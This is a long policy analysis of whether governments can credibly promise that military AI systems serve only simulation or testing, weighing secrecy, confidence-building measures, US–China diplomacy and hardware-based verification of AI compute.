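*Conceal or Reveal* does not recommend hiding everything either. If a state never reveals its clandestine strengths, its adversaries will be "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power", according to the paper's abstract. A government that underrates its opponent may start a war it would otherwise have avoided. In *Article Review 145*, a response from the US Naval War College, Holmes (2020) adds that crews may use a very secret weapon badly because they have never practised with it in realistic conditions. He suggests that states can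 show what a weapon does without revealing how it works.

According to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviets see in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft technology worked, while feeding them false details about how it worked. This is an awkward precedent for assurances about AI, because a rival that remembers it may suspect that any partial disclosure is meant to mislead it.

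Disclosure may also become less attractive as a crisis approaches. Long thinks that revealing a capability in order to avert a war is seldom worthwhile unless the settlement lasts, because the other side can back down, fix its weakness and return two years later. If governments think about their AI in the same way, they will be reluctant to disclose it just when their rivals are most anxious to know about it.

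### Living with hidden software

Lin's account of nuclear forces makes secrecy about AI seem less new. These forces already use computers for tasks ranging from processing radar data to helping officers write reports, and those officers almost certainly use word processors with auto-complete, a form of AI. The public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. Governments have tolerated this kind of ignorance for decades without treating each unknown program as preparation for war.

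Lin also thinks that a state can reduce the danger without learning anything about its rival. It can start with uses such as predicting when parts will fail, where mistakes do little harm and people have time to check the output. It can also change the forces that the computers support. For example, a country without vulnerable missile silos would have less reason to launch on a false warning. Lin offers this only as an illustration and takes no position on whether to scrap the silos.

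However, as Lin himself explains, a programmer can in principle follow a conventional program from input to output, but generally nobody can do that with an advanced machine-learning model, whose rules lie in a vast set of numbers. The owner is therefore less able to vouch for what the system will do.

Older software also caused alarms. In 1979, a training tape ended up on a working American warning computer, one episode in the disputed record of war scares. Lin believes an AI system given all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. Horowitz notes that people who credit luck more than skill for the absence of accidental nuclear war have reason to see added complexity as dangerous. For them, the fact that the world has survived decades of hidden software is poor evidence that more of it is safe.

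### Will AI make rivals easier to read?

A government could rely less on a rival's assurances about AI if it could judge the rival's intentions in other ways. An invasion planned by software still needs ships, fuel and troops, which satellites can photograph. The introduction to the 2026 collection suggests that AI may reduce misperception in a crisis by helping analysts find the important signals in masses of data. Horowitz adds that faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think before responding.

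This hope is hard to reconcile with Geist's argument. If AI exposes what states hide, it also threatens the submarines and mobile missiles that make secrecy tolerable, and if it helps states hide, their rivals become harder to assess. The reassuring outcome would be for AI to reveal an invasion fleet but not a submarine. That is possible, since a fleet in harbour is much easier to find, but a government cannot count on it.

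Geist expects deception to become more common. He writes that states will have to "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness" (quoted in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Insight Turkey's review of his book). One method is to create a situation that supports several plausible readings, none of which the enemy can confirm. An AI system that may or may not have left the laboratory would suit this method. Its owner could benefit from the rival's doubt without deploying anything, but would then not want the rival to believe its assurance that the system is used only for simulation or testing.

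This would affect honest governments too. Geist and Blumenthal warn that even sincere attempts at openness could fail, because each side would suspect the other of building a Potemkin village, a false front to impress visitors. In a 2023 radio interview, KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear*, Geist called AI-aided deception the key development to worry about, but said that faking a nuclear attack well enough to start a war remained difficult because of how governments confirm that one is under way. The contributors to the 2026 collection are more pessimistic. Its introduction describes them as "collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term".

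### Political aims and the decision to fight

States go to war over territory, security and power, and seem unlikely to do so merely because they cannot inspect a rival's computer. Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that contests between nuclear powers depend less on who has more weapons than on who cares more about the outcome and will run greater risks. The summary of the interview also cites the United States, which did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. On this reasoning, the virtual commander matters little unless Beijing already wants to take Taiwan by force and thinks the gains would outweigh the losses.

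Political aims explain why two states are in a confrontation better than they explain how it ends. Once forces are on alert, even leaders who want peace must decide whether the other side is about to attack. An assurance without evidence hardly helps them, because a state planning to attack could offer the same one. They may also have too little time to weigh their aims as calmly as the argument requires. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, writes that Lalwani and Winter-Levy themselves fear arms races, riskier military postures and dangerously short response times, even if nuclear deterrence survives.

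### Overestimating a rival's AI

Rivals may also fear technology that barely works. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, warns that people routinely overestimate new technology. She ran a war game that put players on the brink of nuclear conflict with no clear way to win or back down. Some received a cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. The game's instructions described the extent and duration of its effects as unclear, but players disregarded this uncertainty, and their overestimates made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to attack.

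Exaggerated fears of the virtual commander might seem to support the case for secrecy. If the system is much weaker, and so less dangerous, than foreign planners imagine, a government that overrates it may hesitate to attack China. Secrecy would then deter an attack with almost no downside.

But a government that expects to be attacked will be more alarmed by the same exaggeration. Schneider argues that states may strike because they believe a technology has given them an advantage, or because they believe it has left them too vulnerable to wait. Her game is direct evidence only for the first motive, because the players overrated their own weapon. It does not show how they would have reacted to an enemy's AI. Even so, it counts against the idea that uncertainty leads to caution, because the players knew about the uncertainty and attacked anyway.

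On balance, the overestimation of AI is an argument against secrecy. Horowitz expects experience to correct such inflated beliefs. An American officer can learn the limits of an American model by using it every day, but will never use the Chinese virtual commander and has to judge it largely from what Chinese engineers publish and newspapers report.

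## The view that talks, notifications and declarations can reduce the danger

Foreign officers who know China's virtual commander only from newspapers and journal abstracts might judge it more accurately if they could question the officers who work with it. Supporters of confidence-building measures think such exchanges can make a crisis less dangerous even if neither side proves its claims, because governments misread each other for many reasons besides lying.

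*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A conversation might have cleared up what the American moves meant, but an inspection probably would not have.

### Why talk might help without proof

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the latest US–China steps on AI as confidence-building rather than arms control. These steps have no means of enforcement or verification and do not change the balance of power, so a government risks little by joining. States can also take such steps when they cannot conclude a treaty. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that New START, which limited American and Russian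 strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that non-binding measures do not need congressional approval in the United States.

The fullest list of such measures for military AI is in Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 paper for CNAS, which gives the drawbacks of each and offers them all for discussion rather than as recommendations. Puscas maps the risks and leaves the choice of measures to the states and experts who would be affected by them. Hardly any measure designed for military AI has a track record, so the case for such measures rests on reasoning and on older agreements.

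Some messages commit the sender to something the listener can see. If a state gives notice that drones will fly from a certain airfield on a certain day, its rival can compare that prediction with what its own radars pick up. This check matters because a dishonest state can send any message that an honest one can, which is why Fearon's result about cheap talk seems to rule out reducing the danger through talks, notifications and declarations.

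### Advance notice of tests

A notice of a test gives the date, place, kind of equipment and expected duration, so that a rival does not mistake the activity for the start of an attack.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government puts the chance that its neighbour is preparing to attack at 5 per cent. It then detects a large number of drones taking off near the border. A state preparing to attack would launch them 90 per cent of the time, and a peaceful state would do so 20 per cent of the time, because it also tests drones. The government's estimate rises to 19 per cent, above the 14 per cent at which the rival in the earlier example went on alert.

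Suppose that both states have promised to announce such tests six weeks ahead. A peaceful state keeps the promise 90 per cent of the time. An attacker manages a matching notice only 30 per cent of the time, because it would have to choose its date early and keep to it. If the drones take off on the announced day, the government puts the chance of an attack at about 7 per cent and stays calm. If they take off without notice, its estimate rises to 62 per cent. An honest state that forgets to send a notice is therefore in more danger than it would be without the scheme. The notice must also reach the right people, and Norway's notice of a research rocket launch in 1995 did not.

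A state can use an announced exercise as cover for an attack. In early 2022, Russia moved troops into Belarus for what it called a joint exercise and said they would go home afterwards. On 24 February it invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

Advance notice is much less useful for a war game run inside a computer. If China announced that the virtual commander would fight 500 simulated battles next month, other states could not confirm or disprove it by satellite, so they would have about as much reason to trust the notice as a bare assurance. Notice is better suited to tests on real equipment and to drills like the missile brigade's, in which simulated events sent real crews into position.

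### Openness about testing and approval

A state can publish how it tests and approves military AI without revealing what any particular system can do. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with the legal review of new weapons. The United States encourages other states to conduct such reviews but does not share its own reviews of specific weapons.

Assurances would be clearer if states published the stages a military AI system must pass through before it is used. If a state had told others that commanders may use a system only after laboratory tests, field trials and formal approval, "still in trials" would mean that they may not yet use it. At present, other states have to guess what the phrase covers. Publishing the stages might also ease the fear that a rival is rushing untested systems into service. Some of the testing standards could come from industry. Perry World House observes that commercial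 methods of testing AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement.

A state could cheat by publishing a strict procedure and secretly waiving it or, less obviously, by leaving a system officially on trial for years while planners consult it every week. Horowitz and Scharre worry more about what happens if the measure succeeds, since a rival that learns to test its AI properly will field better weapons. A government has to decide whether it would rather face an adversary whose AI is reliable or one whose AI is prone to accidents.

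### Declarations of where AI will not be used

Governments can also declare that they will not use AI for certain tasks or in certain places. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, rejected the idea of an American "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. Such a declaration addresses the fear that a malfunctioning machine could start a nuclear war.

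Horowitz and Scharre think a promise of human control over nuclear launches would be fairly safe to make. Most states would sign only if it matched what they already did, so they would lose little if another signatory cheated. A government that wants people in charge of its own weapons wants this whatever its rivals do. The exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, which may value automatic retaliation enough to refuse to sign, or to sign and cheat. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, to retaliate if its leaders were killed.

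The same reasoning does not apply to software that plans campaigns. A state that kept such software in the laboratory while its rival secretly used it could be at a disadvantage in a war, so it would care a great deal about cheating. Governments' readiness to renounce AI control of nuclear launches is therefore weak evidence that they would make, or believe, a promise to use a virtual commander only in war games.

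A state can more easily observe where another state's autonomous systems operate than what tasks they perform. Two states could agree to keep autonomous ships out of a stretch of sea, and each could watch for violations. But accidents are often most likely in waters that both sides claim, and either side may fear that keeping its ships away would weaken its claim.

### Incident channels and military talks

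Governments can use an incident channel to warn each other that a system has malfunctioned, or to ask whether something they have detected was deliberate. Such a channel would be useful if a test reached a foreign government's systems, because that government might see only an intrusion. A prompt admission would give it an account to check against its own records.

An attacker could falsely report an accident to gain a few hours, or use the victim's questions to find out how much of the operation the victim had noticed. The American and Chinese experts who warned that leaders might have minutes to judge an AI incident still want both governments to prepare for one. AsiaOne reports that their dialogue helps inform official discussions.

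Talks between armed forces can begin before anything goes wrong. A navy about to send an uncrewed vessel into disputed waters could answer questions and explain how the vessel will behave. Horowitz and Scharre see an advantage in holding such talks privately, because officers then have less need to look strong to an audience at home.

Such a meeting could also settle what it means to assure another state that a system is not used operationally. American officers could ask whether a laboratory system has ever run a current war plan, who reads its results, and whether "confined" refers to its network connections or its purpose. Chinese officers might lie or decline to answer. But if they said only that the system had no connection to forces, the Americans would at least know that China had not promised to keep the system's results out of planning, which would prevent a later accusation that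 it had broken such a promise.

A dishonest state might attend talks mainly to collect intelligence, or suspend them to punish the other side. Meetings between academics carry less risk but also achieve less, because the participants cannot commit their governments.

### Agreed conduct for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet foreign forces, because outsiders can see whether a ship keeps its distance even though they cannot see its code. A state could also announce on its own that its uncrewed vessels will fire only if someone fires at them. If every state did the same and kept its word, no uncrewed vessel would fire first.

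Some versions would add lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous a vessel is. These would be less reliable than a fighter pilot tipping a wing to display missiles, which shows the actual weapons. A light that means "autonomous" is optional, and the vessel's owner can switch it off.

These rules make the distinction between testing and operational use matter less, because a foreign captain has less reason to worry about whether a drone boat is on trial or on patrol if it behaves predictably either way. A dishonest state could still order a vessel to harass a foreign ship and blame the software, or change the code overnight. States also abandon rules that come to put them at too great a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarine crews could not obey the existing law on stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare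 replaced it.

### The record of the Cold War measures

Several Cold War measures lasted for decades, which shows that both sides found them worth keeping. To show that the measures also reduced danger, one needs a case in which a government acted differently because of them.

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow probably reduced the danger in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. He offered no proof. The Soviet Union did not respond as if the United States had entered the war, although it might have stayed calm without the message. Johnson's message resembled an assurance about military AI in that it stated a purpose the other side could not see,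 but the Soviets could have watched where the aircraft went. In December 1979 Leonid Brezhnev used the same line to tell President Jimmy Carter that Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan at its government's invitation, which Carter publicly called false.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet warships, gave crews ways to signal their movements and set up regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre refer to its "perceived success" in reducing accidental escalation. That perception carries some weight because naval officers could compare encounters before and after the agreement, but relations between the two countries were also improving when they signed it. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to contest their right to be there. The United States and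 China made comparable agreements in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters between their forces have continued.

The record of missile launch notification shows mainly that the practice has lasted. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of strategic ballistic missile launches at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep to the 1988 agreement. The notices very likely prevent some alarms, but nobody can measure how many.

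In Europe, the 1975 Helsinki Final Act called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but this was voluntary, and the host decided whether to invite observers. The system worked badly during the 1981 Polish crisis, when the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise near the Polish border without giving the number of troops. The 1986 Stockholm Document required 42 days' notice and extended it to smaller manoeuvres, made observers compulsory at the larger ones, and allowed inspections that the host could not refuse. The improvement that followed is therefore poor evidence that such measures work without verification.

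The later Vienna Document also obliged states to explain unusual military activity. Ukraine asked Russia for such an explanation in February 2022 and did not receive one. The procedure could not prevent the invasion, but Russia's silence was more revealing than an ordinary refusal to disclose secrets, because Russia had agreed to answer.

More recently, agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes on their disputed Himalayan border in 2020. But both armies mostly avoided firearms, as they had agreed to do, and Horowitz and Scharre believe this probably kept the number of deaths down. Like the better Cold War examples, the firearms rule covered conduct that both sides could see, and none of these measures required a state to convince a rival of what hidden software was for.

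### US–China diplomacy from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover AI that helps detect an attack or recommend targets, and does not mention simulation or testing. According to Perry World House, governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

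The next step came during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's list of outcomes, includes a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next exchange due in November. The two militaries had not yet concluded a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, but they agreed to do so "as soon as possible". The memorandum might be more useful for military AI than the dialogue, because it would involve the people who command forces.

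Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a November speech. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him on the dialogue. It says the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings and that either side could use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, a government that stays silent about a failed military test could say it did not think the test serious enough to report.

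EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments intend to exchange good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models. This could help each side build safer systems, but it would not tell either side whether the other had moved its military AI beyond testing. The November exchange may have filled some of these gaps, but as of early December neither government appears to have published an account of it.

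Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His words, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope of the agreement unclear. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign.

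The Chinese account is narrower still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says only that Xi called for better coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. It quotes no promise about military decisions. Neither government has published a text of the understanding Bessent described, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither has explained how it would work. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

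An unwritten understanding still has some value. Each leader could remind the other of it in a crisis, and officers in both countries might cite it when arguing against automation. But the two sides could remember it differently. Like other promises of human control, even the broadest version would permit operational use of AI. Washington and Beijing could both honour it without either learning whether the virtual commander had influenced a real plan.

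### Declarations by larger groups of states

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. The declaration, which is not legally binding, asks states to give each military AI system explicit, well-defined uses and to test it rigorously for those uses. If a state published a system's uses and listed only research or war games, it would come close to giving an assurance of non-operational use. However, the declaration does not require states to publish the uses, and it treats testing as a way to make systems safe before and during service.

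A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has lost the support of the largest powers. China and the United States both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, roughly 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present supported the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

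The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024. The Secretary-General then collected governments' views, including China's. A second resolution a year later provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. This process includes nearly every state but has so far produced no commitments.

None of these efforts calls for states to declare which of their AI systems serve only simulation or testing, or defines what such a declaration would mean. Diplomats could fill this gap without inspectors. Even an agreed vocabulary would make it harder for a government to mislead others with a technically true statement.

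### When trust is lowest

Critics object that these measures work between states that hardly need them and fail between enemies. US–China relations offer good evidence for this. Beijing cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only after the two presidents met in November 2023. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Horowitz and Scharre concede that military dialogues are hardest when states most need them.

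The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that the US–China dialogue on AI requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other when they agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, but the Cuban Missile Crisis had just shown both how easily they might stumble into a nuclear war. A paper from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses the same period to argue for small practical steps when trust is low and grand agreements are unrealistic.

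But the interest has to be strong on both sides, and it may not be. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis channels and safety rules encourage American forces to operate close to China by making this less risky. A government that thinks this way may want its rival to stay nervous, and may deliberately leave crisis calls unanswered. Xiao, of Tsinghua, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that any US–China confidence-building on AI requires efforts to move beyond the security dilemma. If she means that the dilemma must ease first, confidence-building measures cannot be the way to ease it.

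In the commentary *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou, a retired Chinese senior colonel, recalls that the superpowers kept up professional contacts despite their hostility. But he credits verifiable confidence-building measures, so the Cold War precedent also supports those who want checks.

The best answer to the objection is that states can reduce suspicion before a crisis begins. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. A bare assurance sent during the crisis may change very little. But years of accurate notices and routine meetings beforehand might lower the rival's estimate in the earlier example from 30 per cent to 12, below the threshold for going on alert. The rival would then not go on alert, even without proof about the system in question.

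A patient deceiver could build the same record and exploit it once, but that would take a lot of effort and years of accurate notices. A more likely problem is that the record covers the wrong activities. A state can report every missile launch and drone trial correctly for ten years without giving its rival any reason to believe what it says about a program that never leaves a data centre.

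## The view that only verified limits can be believed

Critics of confidence-building measures think a state should believe only what it can check, no matter how accurate its rival's past notices have been. In their view, a promise to use a military AI system only for simulation or testing becomes useful once both sides have turned it into a limit precise enough for inspectors to detect a breach.

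The principle that only verified limits can be believed is an old one in arms control. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, write that an agreement is "only as strong as its ability to verify compliance". CSET's *AI Verification* made a similar case for rules on military AI. Oxford University's *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that governments may not reach an agreement unless they can verify it. No agreement yet gives one army the right to inspect another's AI systems, so the case for this view rests on proposals, a few experiments and the history of nuclear weapons.

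### What a check adds to a promise

In the earlier example, a bare assurance lowered the rival's estimate only from 30 to 29 per cent, because nearly every dishonest owner gave one too. A check helps by catching some of those owners. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number caught depends on the check's weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it.

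Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of owners who falsify the records of known machines, but only 30 per cent of those who use hidden ones. All 300 dishonest owners therefore use hidden machines, and 210 of them pass, along with the 700 honest owners. When an owner passes inspection, the rival puts the chance that it is dishonest at about 23 per cent, still well above the 14 per cent at which the rival goes on alert. If inspectors caught 95 per cent of owners using either method, that chance would fall to about 2 per cent.

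A rival also learns more from a refused inspection when there is an agreement. Without one, an owner that turns inspectors away may only be protecting secrets. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. A state with secrets too valuable to risk would presumably not sign, so one that had signed could no longer use secrecy as an excuse.

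### Four questions and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions. Did the declared work happen as the owner says? Did it comply with the rules? Did the known machines do anything else? And does the owner have hidden machines?

They propose six ways of answering these questions, which they call layers:

- security features inside AI chips
- taps on the cables that carry data between chips
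- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The layers are largely independent, so a flaw in a chip's security would not stop an engineer from reporting a violation. States could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with little preparation. The technical layers are less mature, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until researchers solve many open problems. They also designed the scheme for AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and many military systems may not use that much computing power.

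### Counting chips and sites

Inspectors need to know which machines exist before they can check what the machines are doing. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a register could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Finding the chips already in use is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had located about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It looked only for large sites and used public information, so intelligence agencies could probably find more.

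Trusted servers at known locations can also help to prove where a chip is by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as new but potentially very effective for enforcing American export controls. It assumes that nobody has copied the chip's signing key to another device. The method could reveal that smugglers had taken a chip to another continent, but it is too imprecise to show that soldiers had moved one to the next building.

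A complete register would prove who holds the machines and roughly where. It would not reveal what the machines do.

### Declarations and signed records

The owner first declares confidentially which models, data and code its machines have used. The declaration proves nothing by itself, but it gives inspectors specific claims to test.

The most direct test is attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed record of the software it ran. The chip loads only approved system software at startup. That software calculates a fingerprint of the AI model, a short number that changes if anyone alters the model, and uses a secret key inside the chip to sign a record linking the fingerprint to the model's inputs and outputs. An inspector can check the signature without knowing the key. The record proves that a particular model produced a particular output, provided nobody has extracted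 the key or bypassed the approved software.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a second processor to each AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world and see all data passing between them. A sealed enclosure would hold both processors and erase the signing key if anyone tampered with it. Rival governments could examine the public design and oversee production. The guarantee processor could then report that a model's training had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing how the model worked. It could also refuse to run forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

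Estimates of how soon attestation will be ready depend on what the records have to prove. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proof that a specific model produced a given output as a near-term possibility, because cloud companies already sell the underlying technology. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chips that can attest to whole workloads need more research before governments could depend on them. Attesting to whole workloads is harder because the inspector wants a record of everything the chip did, including anything its owner would rather leave out.

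The security record of existing chips is also poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. An army that wanted to forge records from its own chips would have far more money, as well as physical access to the chips.

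### Re-running work and measuring machines

Inspectors can test a declaration without trusting the owner's chips. The owner keeps a log of its work, and the inspectors choose entries at random and rerun the work they describe on computers that both sides have secured. If the results match, the work probably happened as the owner said. A random check of 200 entries would include at least one false entry about 87 per cent of the time if one entry in 100 were false, but only about 2 per cent of the time if one in 10,000 were.

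The same computation can produce slightly different results on AI chips, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest owner may try to exploit by faking results. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes as an unsolved problem.

Re-running logged work also cannot reveal work that the owner left out of the log. To find it, inspectors could compare the log with the data moving through the cables or with physical measurements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI machines, even if there is no processor that both sides trust.

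Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded more than 23 hours of activity. He gave a detector examples of permitted activity, in which the chip either answered requests with a finished model or sat idle, and set it to flag anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted activity, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

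The detector relied on recordings of permitted work as its examples. When these recordings were incomplete or contained hidden training, it could miss later violations without showing any sign of a fault. Testing it on known training exposed some of these failures but not all.

Kimpson's sensor distinguishes training a model from running a finished one. Even a perfect version might not distinguish a war game from a real campaign, because both could use the same finished model and the chip would probably draw much the same current in each.

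### Inspectors and insiders

On-site inspection is the most familiar method, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as established and highly effective for confirming that chips are where their owner says. An inspection proves that the equipment was there on the day, provided it was genuine. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that men smuggled servers to China and left non-working replicas in their place for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines run and to look for tampering with labels and serial numbers.

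Insiders can report things that no instrument records, such as an officer taking war-game results to a planning meeting, and a whistleblower programme gives them a protected way to do so. Interviewers can look for contradictions between people's accounts, and intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the state's consent. These methods all have precedents, but their reliability is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. An army could limit knowledge of a secret programme to far fewer people, and might punish any who talked to foreigners. Automation may reduce the number further.

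### One declaration, worked through

If a state declared that a named model ran only in one war-gaming centre and let a rival check the claim, the rival would need evidence on at least four points.

| What the state must show | Main methods | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the centre runs | Registered fingerprint, signed records, re-running samples | Whether a modified version runs elsewhere under another name |
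| Where copies exist | Encryption tied to approved chips, chip registers, searches for hidden sites | Whether anyone runs a copy on undeclared machines |
| What the machines connect to | Inspection of cables, network taps | Whether people carry results out by hand |
| Who receives the outputs | Access records, interviews, whistleblowers | How people use what they have read |

Identifying the model is the easiest step. The state registers the model's fingerprint, and the chips sign records that inspectors can compare with it. Retraining produces a new fingerprint, so the state must also register every update. The two sides would have to agree on how much a model can change before it counts as a new one. Otherwise a model closely related to the declared one could help plan real operations without breaching the declaration.

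Inspectors could also find out what the machines connect to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a hypothetical military data centre that has no outside connection and releases only short, verifiable statements of compliance. If the chips' protections held, this would be strong evidence that the model did not control forces directly. But such a centre would be of little use for war-gaming, because its staff need to see the results and discuss them with other officers.

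The largest gap is that a state could run a copy of the model on undeclared machines. Copying a model takes little effort and leaves the original unchanged. Signed records from the centre can show what happened there, but they can't rule out activity elsewhere. Taps on the centre's cables have the same limitation, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared machines to others.

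Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model so that only approved chips can unlock it. This could work well for a model protected this way since its training. If the model was older than the agreement, the state would also have to show that it had deleted every unprotected copy, which no instrument can confirm. Even a protected model could be extracted, and Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to do it. In the example, the state owns the devices, so it would have plenty of opportunity to try.

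The other serious gap is that technical checks cannot show how people use the results. Suppose the model plays 500 war games and a staff officer uses the results to rewrite a real plan. Every technical record would still be true, because the chips ran the declared model in the declared building with no outside connection. Aarne and Petrie observe that whether a use of AI is malicious often depends on what people do with the result, which the chip cannot detect. Whether a use is operational depends on the same thing. Inspectors could ask to read the inputs to see whether a game was based on a real plan, but a state would be reluctant to reveal its plans, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on insiders.

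The hardware could help somewhat with promises about the future. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could stop its chip from working unless the owner installed an authorised update, perhaps every three months. Owners might also commit their chips to a set of rules for a limited time. In the example, the state could lock the centre's chips to run the model only under the agreed conditions until the next update, but the lock would not affect a copy of the model on other machines.

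The checks would therefore give the rival good evidence that the declared machines had no link to forces, but much weaker evidence that nobody used the results in real planning. In a crisis, the technical evidence could arrive within minutes as signed records if both sides had set up the system beforehand, while interviews and site visits would take much longer.

### Large training runs and small deployed systems

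Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and often several months. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event, because it leaves evidence before anyone can use the model. Running the finished model can take far fewer chips, especially if it serves one headquarters instead of millions of customers.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying to hide one might conceal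 10,000 chips or more.

A state can also hide a small system within a large one. If sensors measured the work of a 10,000-chip data centre to within 1 per cent, the error could still equal the output of 100 chips. Baker and colleagues therefore expect sensors to be unreliable for small deployments. They also doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would be enough, since so few people need to be involved. Chip security features and network taps might work, but only on machines the inspectors know about.

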